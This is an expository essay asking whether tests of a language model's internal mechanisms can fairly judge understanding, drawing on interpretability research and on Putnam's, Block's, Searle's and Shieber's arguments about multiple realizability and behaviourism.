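# Multiple realizability objections to mechanism-based criteria of understanding

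## What does it mean to judge understanding by internal mechanism?

A mechanism-based criterion of understanding is a test of a system's internal organization, not only its behaviour. Some philosophers and computer scientists apply such criteria to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because people disagree about whether a system that writes fluent and often correct text understands any of it. One objection to these criteria is based on multiple realizability, the thesis that different kinds of mechanism can produce the same kind of mental state or ability. If the thesis holds for understanding, a test that requires one mechanism will exclude systems that understand by means of another.

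Suppose two students, Karl and Ruth, sit an exam on levers. One question is where a 20 kg child must sit to balance a 30 kg child who is 2 metres from the pivot of a seesaw. Both students write "3 metres", and both get every other question right. Karl has memorized the solutions to last year's paper, which the teacher has reused. Ruth knows that weight times distance must be equal on both sides (30 × 2 = 20 × 3). Their behaviour in the exam is identical, but different processes produce it. If the second child weighed 25 kg, Ruth would work out 2.4 metres, while Karl would have no answer to write. Most people would say that Ruth understands levers and that Karl, so far as anyone can tell, does not.

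### What epistemologists mean by understanding

The difference between Karl and Ruth is close to the one that epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, draw between knowledge and understanding. A person can know a single fact on its own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, she can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, and know very little about why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding involves connections between facts. Even understanding why a cup of coffee spilled means linking the spill to something else, such as the knee that jostled the table. The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections among the pieces of information in a subject. Karl knows that 20 kg at 3 metres balances 30 kg at 2 metres, but he could know hundreds of facts like it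 without seeing what they have in common.

"Grasp" is a metaphor, and several philosophers explain it in terms of abilities. Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld argue that someone who grasps how things connect can do things others cannot, such as apply the understanding to new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. Alison Hills uses the term "cognitive control". In her example, a person may accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the second claim bears on the first. To understand, that person must also be able to draw her own inferences from the relation between the two.

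Other philosophers doubt that these abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan replies that knowledge requires ability too, since a person knows that a traffic light is red only if she would still have got the colour right had things been slightly different. Kareem Khalifa sees nothing special in the abilities that understanding involves. We can adopt a working definition without settling this dispute: to understand a subject is to grasp how its parts connect and to be able to use that grasp in new cases.

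The definition leaves out the feeling of having understood. De Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and according to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. The definition also doesn't specify what has to happen inside a person or a computer for either to grasp connections, and a mechanism-based criterion has to add this.

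### What researchers look for inside a network

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes and which parts of it do the computing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural analysis. The behavioural analyst treats the model as a function *f* from inputs *X* to outputs *Y* and looks only at the pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) for inputs *x* in a finite test set *D*. Karl and Ruth give the same answers on all of *D*, which is last year's exam paper, but different answers elsewhere in *X*. The mechanistic analyst examines the model's internal activity and weights, and so might distinguish a model like Karl from one like Ruth without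 setting a new question.

A *feature* is a pattern of activity in a model that stands for a property or thing. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, which has one dimension for each unit in a layer. When the model processes a piece of text, the values of those units form a point in this space. If **x** is the list of values and **w** is a vector of length one in the feature's direction, the dot product **w** · **x** measures how strongly the feature is active. Researchers prefer directions to single units because a single unit often responds to several apparently unrelated things.

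A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. A simple one, the induction head, completes repeated sequences. Suppose a text has mentioned Michael Jordan, and the word "Michael" appears again. An early component has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael". A later component matches the new "Michael" to that mark and raises the probability that "Jordan" comes next. The circuit does this for any pair of words, even random ones, so it is more than a stored association between two names.

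An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's internal activity or weights, which researchers make to see whether the output changes as they predicted. They may amplify a feature (steering) or switch off part of the network (ablation). Without this test they could mistake a correlation for a cause, since a pattern can match a property perfectly without helping to produce the output. Barez and colleagues therefore count a structure as a feature only if its activity both predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept appears in the model's behaviour. They caution that a direction found to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several forms in which the model represents refusal.

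### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) combine these findings with the epistemology. They argue against the view that language models only match surface statistics about which words follow which. They start from the idea that to understand is to apprehend how things connect, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what is connected.

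Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing appears, and the internal structure that corresponds to it is the feature. The main example comes from Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active for many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of it. It was most active only when the bridge was in the input, which is evidence against its representing bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its own physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

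State-of-the-world understanding connects features according to contingent facts about the world. The bridge could have been in another city, whereas being a mammal is part of the concept of a cat. The structure here is a learned link between features. In Beckmann and Queloz's simplified picture, a layer's weights map the direction for the bridge to a pattern with a large component along the direction for "in San Francisco". Some facts change from moment to moment, and Beckmann and Queloz give Othello-GPT as an example of a model that tracks them. This small network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and represents the current board internally.

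Principled understanding connects many facts under one rule. Its structure is a compact circuit that replaces memorized cases. For example, a small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2) first memorized its examples and later learned a general procedure. On this account, an induction head does not reach this tier, because its procedure is general but does not unify a body of facts.

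Judgments about understanding apply to particular tasks more than to whole systems. Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task. They think it is a mistake to ask where language models as a class belong on the scale, because one model can combine sophisticated circuits with memorized answers and crude shortcuts. People's understanding is uneven in a similar way, and Karl may understand the French Revolution well.

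### Four levels at which to pitch a criterion

Anyone who proposes a criterion of understanding has to decide how much detail about a system's internal workings to require. The table lists four levels, from the least detail to the most, with the Golden Gate Bridge as the example. The last column gives the closest of David Marr's three levels of analysis, which he proposed in 1982 and cognitive scientists still use.

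| Level | What the criterion demands | For the bridge | Nearest level in Marr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | The right response to each input | Correct answers about the bridge, however one words the question | Computational |
| Functional organization | Internal states with the right causal roles | A state that any mention of the bridge brings about and that shapes every answer about it | None of its own |
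| Algorithm and format | A particular procedure or way of encoding | A direction in activation space plays the role of that state | Algorithmic |
| Material | A particular physical make-up | Living nerve cells play the role | Implementation |

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes Marr's computational level as concerning the problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes that get the system to a solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical realization. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on whether AI systems could be conscious, illustrate the levels with the task of sorting a list of names. Several algorithms will sort it (bubble sort, merge sort, quick sort), and a laptop program or a person with index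 cards can carry out a given algorithm. The lower level determines the higher one, but not the reverse. Multiple realizability therefore applies at each step down, and whatever does the job at the lower level is the realizer of the level above.

The table matches Marr's levels only loosely in two places. His computational level covers the ideal solution as well as the actual responses, so it includes more than a record of inputs and outputs, although Chandaria and colleagues equate it with their behavioural level. He also has no separate level for functional organization, which matters a great deal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states, not by its material.

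A third student, Ines, shows why functional organization needs its own row. Asked about the seesaw, she sees that 20 kg is two thirds of 30 kg, concludes that the lighter child needs one and a half times the distance, and arrives at 3 metres without ever multiplying weight by distance. She will be right about the 25 kg child too. Ines and Ruth both keep track of weight and distance and use the connection between them, so their organization is the same at a coarse grain, although their algorithms differ. Karl's organization differs from theirs even at that grain. He passes only a criterion set at the level of input and output, and only if the test stays within his list. A lookup table, which stores a ready-made output for every possible input, would pass that criterion on any test.

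*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places the study of circuits at Marr's level of implementation. But Beckmann and Queloz are interested in the modular-addition circuit because of the procedure it carries out, which belongs to the algorithmic level. Both placements make sense, because a circuit can be described by the parts of the network that compose it or by what those parts compute. Neither description is at the table's material level, since the same network can run on different makes of chip. *Beyond Pattern Matching* uses Marr to diagnose a confusion of levels in debates about language models, and concludes that nobody has yet identified the level at which an adequate description of these models must operate.

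The three tiers could fit in either of two rows. In their abstract, Beckmann and Queloz tie conceptual understanding to features "as directions in latent space" (another name for activation space), which is a demand about format. Elsewhere they ask for representations "functionally analogous" to human concepts, which is a demand about functional organization. A model that encoded the bridge in some other geometrical form would fail the first demand but could still meet the second. Friedman and Duede (2026) take the position furthest from both in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They consider methods that examine a model's internals too fragile to establish whether it has anything like beliefs or intentions, and they want interpretability to rest on behaviour.

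### Part of understanding, or evidence of it?

Criteria of understanding differ in status as well as level. A constitutive requirement is part of what understanding is, so nothing understands without meeting it. An evidential indicator is a finding that makes it more or less likely that something understands, without being part of what understanding is. For example, a correct derivation on a student's scratch paper is an indicator that the student understands levers, but it is not part of what understanding levers is.

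Treating a mechanism as a constitutive requirement and treating it as an indicator lead to different conclusions when the mechanism is missing. Suppose an examiner could look into Ines's head and found no trace of weight being multiplied by distance. If that multiplication is a constitutive requirement, she does not understand levers, however many questions she answers correctly. If it is an indicator, the examiner should become somewhat less confident that she understands them and then give her more seesaw problems. Enough good answers on new problems would restore his confidence.

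The wording of Beckmann and Queloz's three-tier framework leaves open whether internal mechanisms are part of understanding or only evidence of it. They write that conceptual understanding "emerges when" a model forms features. Read strictly, the phrase makes forming features sufficient for conceptual understanding, which could still arise in some other way. Read loosely, it means only that the two occur together. They also write that internal organizations can "underwrite" the kind of unification found in understanding, which could mean either that the organizations are part of that unification or that they support it from outside. The word "indicators" in their title leans towards evidence, since an indicator need not be part of what it indicates.

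Other passages lean towards treating the mechanisms as requirements for understanding. Models that rely purely on memorized answers or shallow shortcuts, the authors write, "clearly fail to understand", and behaviour that justifies crediting a human being with understanding may not justify crediting a language model. The first remark sounds like a requirement, but someone who took mechanisms as evidence could accept it too, because memorizers break down in new cases. To defend the tiers as requirements, one must show that nothing could understand without these structures, whereas to defend them as evidence, one need only show that the structures go together reliably enough with the ability to handle new cases.

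Criteria of this kind face two objections. The chauvinism objection is that a criterion requiring one internal structure denies understanding to systems that have it by other means, just as a rule requiring Ruth's multiplication would deny it to Ines. The asymmetry objection is that we credit people with understanding based on what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, so insisting on inspecting a machine holds it to a standard no person has had to meet.

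## Is it chauvinistic to require a particular internal structure?

The chauvinism objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1967 paper "Psychological Predicates", reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). Putnam argued against the theory that mental states are brain states. According to that theory, being in pain means having a brain in a certain physical and chemical condition, so a creature whose brain cannot get into that condition cannot be in pain.

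### From brain states to functional states

Putnam thought the brain-state theory was possible but unlikely to be true. Scientists found that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, although the two phrases differ in meaning, and they might have found in the same way that pain is a brain state. But the theory's defenders would have to find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in. Any extraterrestrials that feel pain would have to share it too. Evolution might conceivably have produced such a state in separate lineages, since octopuses and mammals have almost identical eyes that evolved from different kinds of cells. But the theory covered every mental state, so one exception would refute it. For example, it would be false if mammals and octopuses can both be hungry but the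 chemistry of hunger differs between them.

Putnam's hypothesis was that pain is a functional state, defined by its causal role. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates this kind of definition with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels and dimes. In its first state, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to its second state. In the second state, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. These rules fully define the two states, so the second could be realized by a lowered lever or a charge in a chip. Putnam added that we identify hungry or frightened animals by their behaviour, and that similar behaviour is a much better reason to suspect similar functional organization than similar chemistry.

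A defender of brain states could reply that pain is one state in mammals *or* another in octopuses *or* a third in Martians. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc, and Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) explained what is wrong with such lists. Suppose some science has a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. To reduce the law to physics, one must find physical kinds P₁ and P₂ such that, by law, an event is S₁ exactly when it is P₁ and S₂ exactly when it is P₂, and P₁ brings about P₂. Fodor's example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". Economists can state truths about monetary exchanges,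 even though it would be astonishing if physics had a law about the things on that list.

Fodor suspected that psychology relates to neurology as economics relates to physics. A nervous system may reach the same psychological end by many neurological routes, and an automaton might have a psychology without neurons. He considered this likely but not proven. If he was right, a psychologist who defines an ability by one of its mechanisms will miss generalizations. One such generalization is that people who understand levers can say where a child of any weight should sit, which is true of both Ruth and Ines.

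### Block's dilemma

Block called a theory of mind "chauvinist" if it denies mental states to systems that have them, and "liberal" if it attributes mental states to systems that lack them. Functionalists accused brain-state theorists of chauvinism and behaviourists, who equated mental states with dispositions to behave, of liberalism. Block argued that functionalists themselves could not avoid both faults at once.

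Block's best-known case is the nation of China. The country's billion people are connected by radio to the nerves of a human-looking body, and each person has one simple task. For example, when the satellites overhead display the letter G and input 17 comes on, one person presses output button 191 and changes the letter to M. Together the billion people carry out a table of states and transitions that describes you, and for an hour the body does whatever you would have done. The system would also have responded as you would to inputs that never came. A functionalist who equates mental states with the states in such a table must say that the system has your mental states. Block found this hard to believe, especially of *qualia*, the felt qualities of experiences such as pain.

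The case is less damaging for understanding than for pain. Block also considered a version in which each person performs one basic operation of human psychology, such as fetching an item from a list or checking whether two items match. He granted that we have good reason to credit this system with beliefs and memories, because every psychological theory true of people would be true of it. He doubted only that it had qualia. The working definition of understanding leaves out any feeling of having understood, so understanding is more like belief than pain. Someone who is sure that the nation of China feels nothing could still hold that it understands levers.

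One version of the criterion requires a system to share the underlying mechanisms of human psychology. Block called the view behind it Psychofunctionalism and thought it chauvinist. He imagined that we meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and argue with them in philosophy journals. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species have different psychological mechanisms. One species stores many results in memory that the other recalculates, and one reasons from a few axioms with many rules of inference while the other uses many axioms and few rules. Block wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that Martians do not really think.

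Block found the same difficulty in descriptions of inputs and outputs. If outputs have to be movements of arms and legs, the theory excludes intelligent snakes, as well as a badly burned person who can communicate only by modulating her brain waves in Morse code. If anything may count as an input or output, a rich enough sheik could arrange Bolivia's finances so that its economy had the same functional organization as he does, and the economy would then count as having a mind. Block held that functionalists now had to show that some description was neither too narrow nor too broad, though he did not call this a refutation. He saw one way out, a "universal psychology" covering every creature with a mind, but said that nobody could yet know whether one was possible.

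### The objection in five steps

Putnam and Block were writing about mental states in general. Applied to a criterion of understanding, their argument runs as follows:

1. According to criterion C, a system understands only if it has internal structure M.
2. Some possible system lacks M but has, by other means, the abilities that M provides.
3. Any system with those abilities understands.
4. So some possible system understands without M.
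5. So C is chauvinist, because it denies understanding to a system that has it.

The argument is valid because 4 follows from 2 and 3, and 5 follows from 1 and 4. Anyone who wants to keep the criterion has to reject at least one of premises 1, 2 and 3.

Premise 1 depends on the words "only if". Martians who understand without M would not refute a researcher who claims only that any system with M understands, since that claim doesn't cover systems that lack M. Nor would they refute a researcher who treats M only as evidence of understanding. Block himself distinguished evidence from requirement when he allowed that resemblance to human psychology might be a condition on our *recognizing* a mind, but asked why it should be a condition on there being one.

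A criterion can also be necessary only within a limited range. David Lewis made this reply to Putnam, using a lottery comparison described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. "There is only one winning number" seems to conflict with the fact that 03 won this week and 61 won last week, until we add "per week". In the same way, there may be one realizer of pain per type of nervous system. Jaegwon Kim gave the idea a general form: if something belongs to structure type S, then it is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P. A criterion of this form could be limited to language models of the present type, and then neither octopuses nor Martians would be counterexamples. It could still be chauvinist within that range if two such models had the same ability by different means. It would also not explain why different structures in a model and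 a person both amount to understanding. Block made the same complaint about lists that define pain separately for each species, because they do not tell us what creatures in pain have in common.

Premise 2 requires only that a system could possibly understand without M. Philosophers dispute how often different brain mechanisms actually produce the same mental state, but if understanding could exist without M, then M is not part of what understanding is. A practical test for existing models could still require M if every model that could realistically be built needed M to have the ability. The test would then never wrongly fail one of these models, even if Martians could understand without M.

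The plausibility of premise 2 also depends on how much detail M includes. If M is a particular chemical process, we can easily imagine a system that gets the same results without it. But if M is keeping track of weight and distance and using the connection between them, it is hard to describe a system that lacks M and could still place every child correctly on the seesaw.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "those abilities" are. If they consist of answering last year's exam questions, Karl's memorized list makes premise 2 true, but premise 3 is false because Karl does not understand levers. Premise 3 is much more plausible if the abilities also include getting the answer right for any weights, explaining why it helps to move the lighter child outwards, and noticing when the plank itself is heavier on one side. But fewer mechanisms will provide all these abilities, so premise 2 then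 needs more support. An objector has to mean the same abilities in both premises, and they must be abilities that guarantee understanding but that a mechanism other than M could also provide.

### Requiring the brain's causal powers

The objection applies most clearly to John Searle's claim in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that a machine which understood would need causal powers equal to those of the brain. To argue for this, Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. His written replies pass for those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

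Searle left open whether materials other than neurons might have the brain's causal powers, just as one can ask whether something chemically unlike chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. If he had required neurons, he would have set a necessary condition at the material level, and the objection would fully apply. His disagreement with functionalists is about premise 3. In his view, a computer with all the abilities of a Chinese speaker would still understand nothing if it only ran a program. To call him a chauvinist for this is to assume that he is wrong.

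One of Block's stories gives some support to premise 3. In a distant part of the universe, tiny people build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them to imitate our kind of matter. You settle there, eat the local food, and after a few years your body consists mainly of their ships. Block thought you would be no less able to think or feel pain, because the electrochemical workings of your synapses would be the same. This is a good reason to believe that what those workings are made of does not matter, but it gives no reason to believe that a program could replace the workings themselves, which is where Searle would locate the brain's causal powers.

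Searle's demand has a more practical defect. He identified the required powers only as the ones that produce understanding, so an examiner testing a computer or a Martian for them would not know what to look for.

### Requiring the human algorithm

A researcher may not care whether a model has neurons and still expect it to solve problems the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this mistake "mechanistic chauvinism". They define it as the tendency to treat any substantive difference between a model's strategy and the human one as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality, even when the model performs at least as well as the average person.

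Their example is a model that has learned a general procedure for adding numbers, but not the one people use. In their view, the model is competent at addition and might even be better at it than we are. The variety of methods people use supports this view. Someone who adds 47 and 38 by rounding 47 up to 50 and subtracting 3 at the end is no worse at addition than someone who writes the numbers in columns and carries the one.

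Millière and Rathkopf in effect have their own mechanism-based criterion, since they require a system's computations to be general and flexible. They say a model that relied on a giant lookup table of memorized sums would not be competent, because it could not apply what it had stored to new cases. Block's imaginary machine, which has a stored reply for every conversation, is a harder case.

Their definition concerns evidence, so it covers more than the five-step objection does. It applies to researchers who treat the human method as necessary, and also to those who merely grow suspicious whenever a model's method is unfamiliar. Such suspicion is sometimes reasonable. Block held that if our only reason to credit a system with a mind is that someone built it to be functionally equivalent to us, then differences in its underlying processing are reasons for doubt. Language models learn by predicting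 text, most of which people wrote, so a version of his principle applies to them. But more evidence can remove this kind of doubt. Once a model has correctly added numbers far longer than any in its training, its odd procedure is no longer much reason to think it lacks generality.

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the only proper standard for models, because humans are the only undisputed examples of thinking that uses language and models acquire their abilities from data that people produced. They reply by treating human abilities as "investigative kinds", a term from the philosopher Ali Boyle. Used this way, human abilities tell researchers what to look for at the start but are not conditions that every competent system must meet. For example, a researcher might begin by looking for something like carrying the one, find a different procedure that works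 on every sum, and revise her idea of what competence at addition involves. Millière and Rathkopf expect that many rounds of such revision could lead to new categories suited to machines rather than people.

They also want questions about a model's competence to be empirical. If the definition of a competence includes its physical implementation in people, a silicon computer will lack the competence by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. They conclude that researchers should work at the algorithmic level, which excludes physical implementation.

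This conclusion does not protect the model in their own example from exclusion. A definition that mentioned the human *algorithm* would exclude a model with a different algorithm, just as a definition that mentioned neurons would exclude silicon. Their claim that competence depends on generality and flexibility does protect the model. Many different algorithms have these properties, so the claim is about functional organization, one level above the algorithm. Putnam eventually moved in the same direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1988 that systems in different computational states can share a mental state, using multiple realizability against the functionalism he had first used it to defend.

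### Requiring only that something unify the cases

A more modest criterion would require that something inside a system connect the cases it handles, but would leave the algorithm and format open. Ruth and Ines both meet it, as do Martians of either design. To show that this criterion is chauvinist, an objector would need a system that has the rich abilities even though nothing in it connects one case with another. Karl is not an example, because he fails on new cases. Apart from a table too large ever to build, examples are hard to think of.

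The modest criterion is more open to the charge of liberalism. In the seesaw problem the heavier child contributes 30 × 2 = 60, so a spreadsheet cell that divides 60 by the other child's weight will give the right distance every time. The cell holds one short rule that unifies indefinitely many cases, yet few people would say that the spreadsheet understands levers. It cannot apply the rule to a crowbar, or detect that the rule fails when someone moves the pivot. To exclude it, we would have to say more about what the unifying structure must connect with. But every addition raises the risk of excluding some Martian, which is the chauvinism side of Block's dilemma.

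### The three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz do not require a system to use the same algorithm as humans. They say that language models, unlike people, run many different mechanisms in parallel, and they still think that the models' internal organization can support something like understanding. Their framework risks chauvinism because it assigns particular structures to the tiers, but only if we read the tiers as requirements, and their wording leaves unclear whether we should.

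In the first tier, conceptual understanding, the structure is a feature encoded as a direction. Beckmann and Queloz argue that training is likely to produce directions because separating inputs along lines is the simplest way for a network to tell them apart. They also allow that movement through an angle, as well as along a line, can encode a change of meaning. Their argument that the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents the bridge draws on functional role semantics, the theory that a state represents something because of the part it plays in the system. The feature must help to cause the model's behaviour concerning the bridge, and the way the model uses it must explain why that behaviour succeeds. A state in some other format could meet both conditions, so a criterion that required directions would wrongly exclude it.

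A system with no single state for the bridge is a harder case. Such a system might have thousands of separate detectors, one for each way of mentioning the bridge, each with its own links to the right answers. Suppose we tell it that the bridge has been painted grey. If its answers change only for the wording we used, the system has not connected the different ways of mentioning the bridge, and we are right to deny that it has conceptual understanding. If its answers change for every wording, something must pass the information from one detector to the rest. That mechanism plays the role of a unifying state, even if it is spread across the whole system and does not resemble a direction.

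The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, includes keeping track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its internal board. A program could instead keep only the list of moves and work out the board afresh before each reply. It would store less and calculate more, which is one of the differences Block imagined between humans and Martians. A criterion that required a board representation to persist from move to move would exclude this program because of its design, even though the program could answer the same questions about the game. The criterion should require only that the position of the discs, however the program works it out, affect what the program does next.

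In the third tier, principled understanding, the required structure is harder to separate from the understanding itself, because a compact circuit is roughly the form a rule takes inside a network. Without any demand for compactness, nothing distinguishes this tier from a large store of memorized answers. But compactness comes in degrees. Addition on a twelve-hour clock has 144 cases, one for each pair of hours. A system might store all 144 answers, use twelve rules such as "move on nine hours" that each cover twelve cases, or use a single rule for every case. Requiring the single rule would exclude the system with twelve, which captures much of the pattern and can handle pairs that were not in its training data. Requiring the shortest possible circuit would also be arbitrary, since Ruth and Ines could use methods of different lengths and understand levers equally well.

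## Why not judge understanding by behaviour alone?

A test that refers only to behaviour cannot be chauvinistic about mechanisms, so a Martian or a computer can pass on the same terms as a person. It also holds machines to the standard we already apply to people. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands levers asks questions and marks the answers.

### A benchmark for people and machines

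Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, defend judging understanding by behaviour alone. They reply to critics such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who doubts that language models understand anything, on the grounds that they do not reason or resemble the cognitive processes in animal and human brains. Barman and colleagues see no reason why different mechanisms could not produce understanding. They add that we rarely inspect the mechanisms in people either, and rely on exams and exercises instead. They conclude that scientific understanding "is, or at least involves," an ability, and that examiners should measure it by what a person or machine can do.

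They propose three kinds of question. What-questions test whether someone has the relevant information, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions test whether they can arrange information into an explanation, for instance of why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. W-questions ask what would happen, or would have happened, under other conditions. A student might have to say how a weight on a spring would move if the spring were stiffer or broke. To answer, she needs a good explanation and must know where it stops applying. Experts in each science would write the questions, and the score would depend on how many answers were correct, with some questions counting for more. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and someone who can answer why-questions but not w-questions still has some.

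To guard against memorized answers, Barman and colleagues want examiners to keep the answers off the internet and to ask for comparisons that no textbook makes. These precautions would catch Karl. They are also consistent with judging by behaviour alone. Karl fails because he lacks an ability, whatever is going on in his head.

This benchmark has an advantage over the best-known behavioural test, the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Correct answers to experts' questions are harder to fake, and they don't have to sound human. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), pointed out that judges in a Turing test might reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought seemed "machinish". They might also accept a mindless one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist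 by picking out key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

To refute the behavioural view, a critic needs a system that would pass every behavioural test and still not understand. Karl is not such a system, because a single new question is enough to show that he does not understand.

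### Block's conversation machine

Block set out to describe such a system, but first gave the behaviourists the best definition of intelligence he could. He used "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. On the behaviourist definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, including those nobody ever makes. Because the definition refers to a capacity, it also covers a paralysed person or a clever person who pretends to be stupid. Block granted, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists could say what counts as "sensible" without circularity.

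He then described a machine that meets the definition:

1. Its programmers choose a length for the conversation, say one hour. A person can type only a finite number of different things in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite too.
2. The programmers list every opening remark a judge could type and write one sensible reply to each. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
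3. Under each reply they list every remark the judge could make next, write a reply to each of those, and continue until they have filled the hour. The result is a tree in which every path from the root to a tip is a complete sensible conversation.
4. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the matching branch and prints the reply stored there. It looks up the next remark from that point in the tree.

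The machine does nothing else. If a judge describes the seesaw and then changes the second child's weight to 25 kg, the machine prints "2.4 metres" because a programmer once worked out the answer for exactly that conversation.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything a judge might type, so it is intelligent by the behaviourist definition. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he called *psychologism*. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one is intelligent. The argument applies equally to understanding, since the machine answers every question about levers although nothing in it connects weight with distance.

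### Could anyone build it?

Suppose the judge has 20 turns and could type any of 1,000 sensible sentences at each. The tree then has 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ paths. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole path, the machine would need ten billion Earths.

Block considered a much larger figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The tree is smaller because it needs only one reply to each of the judge's remarks. If half the sentences are the judge's, the tree has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ paths.

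In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used numbers like these to defend the Turing test. Shieber conceded Block's point that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence, because we can conceive of Block's machine. But he argued that, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a pass could still be a statistical proof that the machine being tested had not memorized its replies.

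Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumed that English carries 5 bits of information per word and that people speak 200 words a minute, a rate β of about 16.7 bits per second. A conversation lasting *t* seconds can then go in about 2^(β*t*) different ways. A store of *N* bits can cover all of them only up to

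*t* = log₂(*N*) / β.

Shieber first imagined a store as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. This store would be far denser than any real memory, but it would run out after 36.6 seconds of conversation. Because *t* grows only with the logarithm of *N*, a universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, would add 0.6 seconds. The 36.6-second limit falls to about 27 seconds if signals from the far parts of the store have to arrive in time. A device one mile in radius, holding a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds. At the same rate, 10⁶⁰ paths cover about 12 seconds of conversation, so a figure of 1,000 sentences per turn greatly understates what a judge could say.

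Block anticipated the objection that his machine was impossibly large. He answered that the behaviourist definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it, even if it is physically impossible. He added that if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible, the whole tree might fit into a space the size of a head. This might require different laws of physics, but the laws of human psychology could stay the same.

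Block and Shieber are both right, because they are discussing different claims. Block's machine, whatever its size, counts against the claim that understanding *is* a capacity for certain behaviour. It does not count against using behaviour as evidence, since a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever a judge brings up is not reading from a complete table. Shieber's defence of the test thus treats behaviour as evidence about what happens inside the machine.

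The defence has limits. Shieber acknowledged that he had shown only that Block's argument against the test fails, not that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. Block also mentioned a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored trees with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would only have to do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored during a long test and stops listening. Physical limits also don't prevent a machine from storing the answers to a fixed list of questions. A phone can easily store 10,000 answers, so a benchmark like the one Barman and colleagues propose depends on a supply of new questions.

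### Whose intelligence is it?

Some people will say that the intelligence in the machine's conversation belongs to the people who compiled the table. Block said this himself and compared the machine to a two-way radio. If you talk to an intelligent person by radio, sensible replies come out of the loudspeaker, but nobody credits the radio with thinking of them. Unlike the person on the radio, who hears your question, the programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything.

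Block held that a programmed machine could have intelligence of its own. If programmers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, it finds its own solutions, just as our intelligence is our own although our parents helped to produce it. The table is different because programmers wrote each reply for the conversation in which it appears, so if the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it.

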